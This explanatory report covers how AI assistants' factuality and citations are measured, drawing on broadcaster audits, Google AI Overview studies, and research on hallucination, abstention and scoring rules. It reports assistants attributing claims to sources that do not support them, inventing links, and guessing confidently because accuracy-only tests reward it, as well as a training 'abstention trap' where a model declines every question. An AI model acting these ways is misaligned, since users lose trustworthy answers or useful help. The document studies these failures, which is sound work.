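Every sentence in the answer is true, so its FActScore would be 100%. But the answer leaves out the interaction Ben asked about, so he would probably conclude that he can take the two together. Checking claims one at a time cannot detect a false impression given by the answer as a whole.

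$F_1@K$ doesn't solve this, because it counts supported claims whether or not the reader needs them. Sixty more true facts about the history of ibuprofen would raise the answer's recall to 100%. Min and colleagues give a real example, a biography of Mary I of England that had high precision but explained only how she lost her place in the line of succession, not how she regained it and became queen. A related problem is that all claims have equal weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong date for the drug's invention.

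The image questions in the FACTS suite suggest a better approach. People list the essential facts for each question, and a response passes only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. If the one essential fact were "ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril", the answer above would fail. But someone has to write a list for each question, which is impossible for everything people ask assistants. The pass mark can also be lenient. Cheng and colleagues set it at half of the essential facts when they checked how the automatic judge graded coverage.

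Vague claims also pass easily. For example, SAFE extracted the claim "*All My Sons* has key themes", which is hard to get wrong and gives a reader no information about Arthur Miller's play. VeriScore filters out some of these claims, and FACTS Grounding rejects a response that is vague throughout. But if a model can't give the year somebody was born and writes "in the 1940s" instead, neither would necessarily penalise it.

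Finally, a score is only as reliable as the evidence used to check the answer. Fan and colleagues warn that an ambiguous search extract may seem to confirm a false claim, while a true claim can fail the check because its proof is in a table or footnote that the extract leaves out. Wikipedia is more consistent but not always right. One of the Perplexity AI errors that Min and colleagues examined came from a Wikipedia article that wrongly said a film had won its director several awards, citing a news story that didn't say so. The model had repeated the article accurately, and the raters caught the mistake only because a table elsewhere in Wikipedia listed a single award.

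## Do the citations in today's assistants support what they say?

A link after a sentence suggests that the linked page backs the sentence. To find out how often it does, researchers go through an answer one statement at a time and calculate two shares:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all statements}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

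Suppose Ben asks about his painkiller again and gets five sentences with six citations to pages A to E.

| Sentence | Relevant content of the cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril. | A: this warning | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The combination can also harm the kidneys, especially in older people. | A: the harm to the kidneys. B: the higher risk in older people | Yes | 2 of 2 |
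| Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. | C: only doses for children | No | 0 of 1 |
| Naproxen raises the same concern. | No citation | No | None given |
| Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor. | D: this fact. E: only an unrelated drug | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Pages A and B both count for the second sentence because it needs both. All five sentences are true, so the answer would get full marks on a test of factuality, but Ben can confirm only three of them from the links. A claim can also be well supported by its source and still be false, as with GopherCite's claim that Red Bull gives people wings.

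Scores also depend on the marking rules. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, passes some answers that stricter rules would fail. It lets consecutive sentences share a citation, and when only a reference's title is available, it counts the reference as support if the title looks relevant.

### Early audits

In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets the standard if a reader would agree with it when it begins "according to this source". In 2023, Gao and colleagues at Princeton University built ALCE, an automatic benchmark based on the same idea, which uses a language model trained to check whether one text follows from another. On questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, even the best systems lacked complete citation support half of the time.

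Also in 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang at Stanford University had people check the citations of four search chatbots: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the chatbots' sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Perplexity's recall was about 69% and YouChat's 11%. The chatbots with worse citations tended to be rated more useful, apparently because the better-cited ones stuck closely to the wording of web pages, even when the pages didn't quite answer the question. A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings alone could therefore make its citations worse.

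### The broadcasters' study of 2025

The best-known audit since then is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In it, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from the free versions of four assistants. The main figures come from 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions.

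The organisers took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and kept those that most of the broadcasters had covered. They did not select for difficulty or try to trick the assistants. Every prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists rated each answer without knowing which assistant had written it. They assessed its accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions of its own. A problem was "significant" if it made a material difference, which for accuracy meant it could materially mislead a reader.

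| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and the rate varied little between assistants. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

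Excluding Gemini lowers the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a significant sourcing problem to 18%. About 42% of Gemini's answers contained no link to a specific page, and 54% included claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to check. One answer about the Los Angeles fires attributed its main points to CBC News, a Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led there. The BBC/EBU team suspects that Gemini responded to the request for the broadcaster's reporting only by naming the broadcaster. If so, someone who typed just the question might see fewer false attributions.

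The test was generous in another way, because many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their websites lifted the blocks while collecting answers. The ratings also involved a good deal of judgement. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, which may reflect differences in language, websites or raters. The raters also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. These limitations make the exact percentages less certain, but they don't explain away clear factual errors, such as naming a dead pope as the current one.

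The BBC compared its 237 answers from the new round with 362 answers from the same four products that it had rated in December 2024. The share with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be due to chance alone. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Gemini's sourcing problems stayed at about 47%, while those of the other three fell to between 10% and 15%. The comparison is imperfect in both directions. The first round used paid versions of some products, which should have made the later free versions look worse, but the later questions were less likely to concern developing stories, which are harder for assistants.

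The 2025 round tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini, but ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5 by the time the study appeared. EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

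### Links in medical answers

In 2025, Wu and colleagues at Stanford published SourceCheckup, an automatic tool that checks whether the pages cited in a medical answer support its statements. Its verdicts matched those of a panel of doctors about 88% of the time. On 800 medical questions, between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support.

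GPT-4o is now an old model, and some of the others tested had no web search, so they had to produce web addresses from memory. The GPT-4o finding is more relevant to today's products because it shows that retrieval alone did not solve the problem.

### Why do audits of Google's AI Overviews disagree?

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Google says they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Three audits in 2026 checked whether the cited pages supported the text.

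| | Popular searches | Factual quiz questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | March–April 2026 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
| Overviews checked | 7,491 | 1,609 | 3,474 |
| What could support a claim | Any page cited anywhere in the overview | Only the passages that the links pointed to | The pages cited for that statement |
| Supported | 89% | 67% | 47%, or 57% after correction |

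*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports the audit of popular searches. Of 98,020 claims, 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed with each other. According to one overview, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited article, it would only loop around it. The researchers could not read social media pages. If those pages had supported every doubtful claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

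Unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so if each claim had an independent 89% chance of being supported, only about 22% of overviews would have no unsupported claims. The actual figure was 42%, and in 2.7% of overviews more than half of the claims lacked support. The 89% average therefore understates the risk to someone who reads one of the less reliable overviews.

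*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Webb's company, Oumi, audited Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times, using questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA and Oumi's own claim-checking model. The overviews gave the right answer 91% of the time, but only 39% were both correct and supported in every claim. Google replied that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for, and, according to The Decoder, said the study had "serious holes". Webb answers that Gemini models score about the same on a corrected version of the questions. A bigger weakness is that Oumi compared each overview only with the passages its links pointed to, so a claim failed even if the supporting sentence was one paragraph further down the page.

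*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used much harder questions, taking 3,611 about health from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with marking criteria written by physicians. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

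Agnoli and colleagues checked the statements with an earlier Oumi model, which was too strict. On a sample of 100, people judged 67% supported and the model 54%. Correcting for this raised the overall figure from 47% to 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. That figure covers only statements with a citation, and another 4,996 factual statements had none. Citation recall, which counts these as unsupported, is about 40%, excluding statements whose sources the researchers couldn't fully read.

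The topic doesn't explain the low figure, because Xu and colleagues found 95% support on health. But their sample included only 74 health overviews, all answering popular searches, which are usually short. The result also depends on which pages count as support. An overview with eight links can easily attach the right page to the wrong sentence, which passes their test but fails the stricter one. The stricter test better reflects what a reader finds after clicking the link beside the sentence.

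Both academic audits found that the cited sources were slightly lower in quality than the top few search results. Xu and colleagues found the cited websites slightly less credible than the top three results, though more credible on average than the first page as a whole. Agnoli and colleagues compared cited pages with the top five results and found more commercial health sites such as WebMD and fewer pages from hospitals and governments. So an overview may well cite better pages than those far down the list, but someone who used to read the first few results gains nothing in source quality.

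### Does a good citation mean a good answer?

Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade each overview against the physicians' criteria. The share of supported statements in an overview was unrelated to its accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01), and overviews without any sources scored about as well as the rest. Where the physicians had named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid, 22% of overviews made such a claim.

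One possible reason is that the model answers largely from what it learned in training and the citations come afterwards, as could happen with GopherCite. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no overviews produced without retrieval for comparison.

Checking citations may still be useful. The correlation compares whole overviews, so it doesn't show whether a supported sentence is more likely to be true than the unsupported one next to it. Most of the lost accuracy points also came from missing content, which no citation could reveal, and errors by the two automatic graders would hide a weak relationship. Among shorter questions, the correlation was slightly positive. However, the result does undermine a shortcut Ben might use, where he checks one or two links and then trusts the whole answer.

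### Do newer models cite better?

Webb reports the most direct comparison. Oumi put the same 158 questions to Google's AI Overviews in late 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and again in early 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, but with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |

Accuracy seems to have risen while support fell. With so few questions, the small rise in accuracy could be chance, but the fall in support probably isn't. The 37% and 56% are shares of all the answers, not of the correct answers as The Decoder reports. These results cover one product and one set of questions, and Google may have changed more than the model.

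*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examines research agents, which read many web pages and write long reports. As the agents searched more, their cited claims became less factually accurate, while simpler measures, such as whether the links worked, stayed about the same. A developer who monitored only those measures would miss the decline.

Results on resistance to propaganda are more encouraging. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sources, put 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, though AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026).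 The test measured whether the answers challenged the falsehoods, which an answer can do even with poor citations.

### Which failures can grounding fix?

Grounding works well against some bad citations and does nothing about others.

| Failure | Do recall and precision detect it? | Can grounding fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source is invented | Yes, if someone opens the link | Almost entirely |
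| The source is real but doesn't support the statement | Yes | Partly |
| The source is weak but the answer reports it correctly | No | No |
| The answer uses only one side of the evidence | No | No |

Invented sources are the easiest to prevent, because software can refuse any link to a page it hasn't fetched, but they still occur. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were made up, and warns that tests based on the assumption that every link is real make citations look too reliable. In the broadcasters' study, some invented links pointed to the broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted its coverage of a controversial subject. Software can prevent invented quotations in the same way. In 2022, GopherCite could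 already be restricted to copying exact passages.

It is harder to stop an assistant from citing a real page for something the page doesn't say. In one small but serious change, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. Its source had recorded 219 events but studied only 29, so climate change had intensified 86% of the events studied, not 11%. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

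A developer can have a second model compare each sentence with its source before the user sees it. This should catch many citation errors, but the judge models in FACTS Grounding passed between a third and a half of ungrounded responses. The right fix also depends on the type of error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) distinguishes statements that nothing in the system's material supports from statements that the material supports but the citations don't cover. Unsupported statements have to be replaced, but if only the citation is at fault, a better one is enough.

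Grounding can't help when an answer faithfully reports a poor source. When asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity relied on a satirical column for the claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostility. Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for the claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Selecting sources more carefully, for example by checking the date and type of page, would help here. But Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of sources and the support for claims were largely independent, so better selection wouldn't fix the unsupported statements.

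One-sided selection is the hardest failure to notice, because every sentence may have a good citation. When a Czech broadcaster asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate but gave only one side's views. WebGPT's developers had warned about this kind of cherry-picking.

Two answers can contradict each other even when each follows its own sources. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. The AI Overview was inconsistent with the featured snippet, an extract from a single web page, in 33% of the cases where both appeared.

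The broadcasters' ratings for context come closest to measuring one-sided selection, and 14% of answers had significant problems with context. Finding these problems required journalists who already knew the stories, and checking a single answer could take them several hours. Few people would spend that long checking an answer about a painkiller, even if they opened the links.

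## Can models be made to admit that they do not know?

Few users will spend hours checking an answer, so it would help if assistants declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. GopherCite had an "I don't know" option in 2022, but many later models answered anyway. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

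*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper by four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, uses the example. It argues that some false statements follow statistically from learning to predict text, and that they survive later training because most tests reward guessing.

### Errors from rare facts

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects people's names with their birthdays. If the training text never gives a date, the model cannot work it out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the share of such missing facts from the facts that appear only once. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in a large body of text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then about 20% of the birthday mentions in further text of the same kind would concern people whose birthdays the first text never gave.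 A model that imitates this text will also give birthdays for such people, and will have to invent the dates.

Let $\text{sr}$ be the share of training examples that state a fact found only once, $N$ the number of examples and $|E|$ the number of possible wrong answers to each question. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

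A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. With that number and a billion examples, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point, so if 20% of the facts are one-off, the model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong, minus $\delta$. The $\delta$ term measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training text, and ordinary text-prediction training tends to make it small.

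Kalai and colleagues base their proof on the idea that writing valid sentences is at least as hard as judging whether sentences are valid. Any model can serve as a judge by calling a sentence valid if the model assigns it a probability above some threshold. They show that the model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice this judge's misclassification rate.

The result applies to a model before its developers turn it into an assistant, and it assumes error-free training text. Models also hallucinate for reasons other than the rarity of a fact. Academic references usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented them. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes text as tokens rather than letters. The proof does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because a program could avoid it entirely by using a calculator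 and a fixed list of answers and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

### Measuring whether a model knows what it knows

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a model is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Researchers can take the confidence from the model's internal probabilities or ask it to state a percentage. They then group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

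$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 72 right, then gives another 100 at 60% and gets 57 right. The gaps are 18 and 3 points, and the error is 10.5 points.

A model can abstain usefully only if its confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right on three questions in four and states 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt.

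Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated text predictor must make errors, which seems paradoxical. Suppose such a predictor has no information about a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities accurately reflect its lack of information. The falsehood arises when the software draws one date and prints it as a fact. An assistant that declined to answer whenever the highest probability was this low would avoid the error without needing more information.

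Models seem to contain some of the information they need. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and less so afterwards. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes a circuit for "I don't know" that Anthropic found was on by default in one of its models. A signal for familiar names switched the circuit off, sometimes even when the model didn't know the answer. Ibuprofen is a very familiar name, so a similar mistake could give Ben a confident answer about an interaction the model knows little about.

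### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, which is higher than the zero given for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

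*Why language models hallucinate*, from OpenAI, illustrates the effect with the SimpleQA test results of two OpenAI models. The results come from the GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with GPT-5 in August 2025.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse their ranking.

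Scores matter because developers use them to choose between versions of a model, and sometimes train on the test questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When developers use it for reinforcement learning, a response without the right number earns nothing, so the model gets no reward for saying that it can't solve a problem. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance whenever the search finds nothing useful.

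### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and scoring as follows: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above the threshold.

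| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | 0 |

At $t = 0.75$, a model that is 60% sure should decline and one that is 90% sure should answer. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2.) At $t = 0.9$, a model that is exactly 90% sure has an expected score of zero whether it answers or declines.

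Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations have used. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which the researchers call an "open rubric", and to do so in the mainstream tests that developers already care about. A model could then guess freely in a quiz but hold back on a question about medicines, because the two call for different confidence thresholds.

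In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this on four leading models of late 2025. They used a simple safeguard in which the model answers a question twice, compares the two answers and declines to answer if they disagree. The table shows the results on SimpleQA when the questions included no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

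| | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rules, the check improved the results at every penalty level. With no penalty, the model used the check to choose the better of two answers instead of declining.

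However, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The trial shows that accuracy scores discourage one safeguard, but it doesn't establish that developers have dropped safeguards for this reason, or how much of today's hallucination is due to scoring.

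Models still answer inconsistently often enough for such checks to be useful. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. In December 2026 the best model did so in 92.4% of cases.

### Wrong answers and refusals in late 2026

OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, each with a single correct answer, and its graders record declined questions separately from wrong answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, leaves open whether a model that does well on short questions is also accurate in long answers. The benchmark also had incorrect answer keys, near-duplicate questions and an uneven spread of topics. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues cut it to 1,000 cleaner questions.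 Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on these at the time, an F1 of 55.6.

This F1 score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts $A$ of $n$ questions and gets $C$ right, its score is $2C/(n+A)$. As with $F_1@K$ for long answers, guessing raises the score when the chance of being right is more than half the current score. At a score of 55.6, a guess helps if the model is more than 28% confident. This threshold discourages guessing more than plain accuracy does, but it is far too low for medical advice.

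AA-Omniscience treats errors more strictly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues built it for the testing company Artificial Analysis (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover business, humanities, science, health, law and software, and the models answer from memory. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

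When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the actual gain is larger than the difference in scores.

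The leaders reached these scores in very different ways. The shares below follow from the published scores and rates, with rounding.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Net score (penalty 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model on the list but guessed far more often than Gemini. It scores higher than Gemini only if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. Someone preparing for a quiz might well choose Claude, while Ben would be safer with Gemini. Both assistants can search the web in ordinary use, so these figures don't measure how often their users see false answers.

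Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did *not* get right. Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of about 69%, although only 22% of its responses were wrong. A low rate means little without the share of right answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right and declined or only partly answered about half. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly everything it didn't know.

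Developers do not always publish both hallucination and refusal rates. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, gives a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no refusal rate. The hallucination rate seems to measure false claims about the model's own abilities, so it is weak evidence of how often the model makes false claims about medicine or history.

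### Training models to abstain

During reinforcement learning, developers can directly reward a model for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Changing the reward shifted the balance between avoiding wrong answers and preserving accuracy.

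Too much reward for declining to answer can make a model stop trying. If most of its early attempts at hard questions fail, declining becomes the easiest way to score. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". In one set-up, a model was soon declining every question. The paper's own method, which adjusts the reward to what the model knows, largely avoided the trap while accuracy kept improving.

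### What abstention costs and what it misses

Users may not want caution, and if raters share that preference, training favours guessing regardless of what the tests reward. A developer whose assistant often declines to answer may lose customers to a competitor whose assistant doesn't. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether confident wording also makes users trust wrong answers.

Models that decline to answer when unsure can become much less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. But of two small models in the same test, Llama-3.1-8B declined more often than Gemma-2-9B, yet it described just as many subjects correctly (38.8%) and hallucinated on fewer (30%, against 59%).

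The scoring rule also assumes that declining is harmless, but Ben might then turn to a worse source. If an error loses $L$ points and declining loses $c$, answering gives the higher expected score when confidence is above $(L-c)/(1+L)$. With $L = 3$, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.4 lowers the threshold from 75% to 65%. A better refusal would reduce $c$. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model which declines should also explain where to find reliable information. For example, the assistant might tell Ben that it is unsure and that a pharmacist can check the combination. The rule also covers only answering and declining, although models can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means.

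Abstention helps least with errors that all the sources share. If every website about a drug has copied the same wrong dose, the model will be confident and will give the same answer if asked again. Some of the theory excludes such errors by definition. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, a "fact" is anything the source documents could contain, so a model that repeats an error from Wikipedia is not hallucinating. Tests can miss these errors too. AA-Omniscience takes its answers from authoritative sources, so if one of them gave the wrong dose, the test would mark down a model that gave the right one.

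## Do people still check and reason for themselves?

DeepMind's 2024 report suggested that assistants could become people's main route to information. By late 2026 they had become a common route, but surveys don't show them close to being the main one.

| Use of AI | People surveyed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read AI summaries in search results | US adults, February 2026 | 60% |
| Ever use chatbots to search for information | US adults, February 2026 | 42% |
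| Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | US adults, June 2026 | 34% |
| Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes | US adults, October 2025 | 22% |
| Ever use chatbots for news | US adults, February 2026 | 13% |
| Use chatbots for news weekly | Global survey, 2026 | 10% |
| Have AI as their main source of news | Global survey, 2026 | 1% |

The US figures come from Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report the February survey in *Americans and AI 2026*, and Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* gives the exact share for searching. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) cover the June survey in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. The global news figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

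These percentages measure how many people get information from AI, not how much of their information comes from it. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month and gets all their other information from television is part of the 42%. Only the share who read AI summaries exceeds half, and many searches don't produce a summary. Older sources are still more widely used for health information. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* found that 85% of adults got health information from doctors and other providers at least sometimes, and 60% from major health websites.

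Use of AI assistants is growing unevenly. Weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, but Press Gazette reports no rise in the UK or the US. Information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT conversations in the year to mid-2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Small shares can still mean many people. OpenAI estimates that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Surveys also miss indirect use, such as when a doctor consults an assistant before answering a patient.

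### Who opens the sources?

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. On search pages with an AI Overview, people clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

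The 1% may be slightly too low because the researchers reloaded the search pages in April, when some links could have changed, and recorded at most three cited sources per overview. Google chooses which searches get an overview, which weakens the comparison between 8% and 15%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of each search and for differences between users, but people may still have wanted different things from the two kinds of search.

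Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoid this problem with an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. US volunteers used a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
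|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 72% | 54% |

Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On searches that didn't trigger one, the two groups behaved alike, so the overviews very probably caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, but Google doesn't place them at random, so the kind of question may matter as well as the position.

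Even with the overviews hidden, more than half of these searches ended without a click to another site. AI summaries strengthened an existing habit of stopping at the results page. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone was worse informed as a result. For a question like when a library closes, reading the answer and moving on is sensible. Participants in both groups gave similar ratings for how easy it was to find information and how good the results were.

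Summaries might reduce clicks less when people need the documents themselves. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people used a search engine for research literature. They clicked on 3.8 results on average with AI summaries and 4.7 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Chatbot users open somewhat more links, at least when researchers are observing them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that participants clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates of any chatbot tested. Participants were highly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

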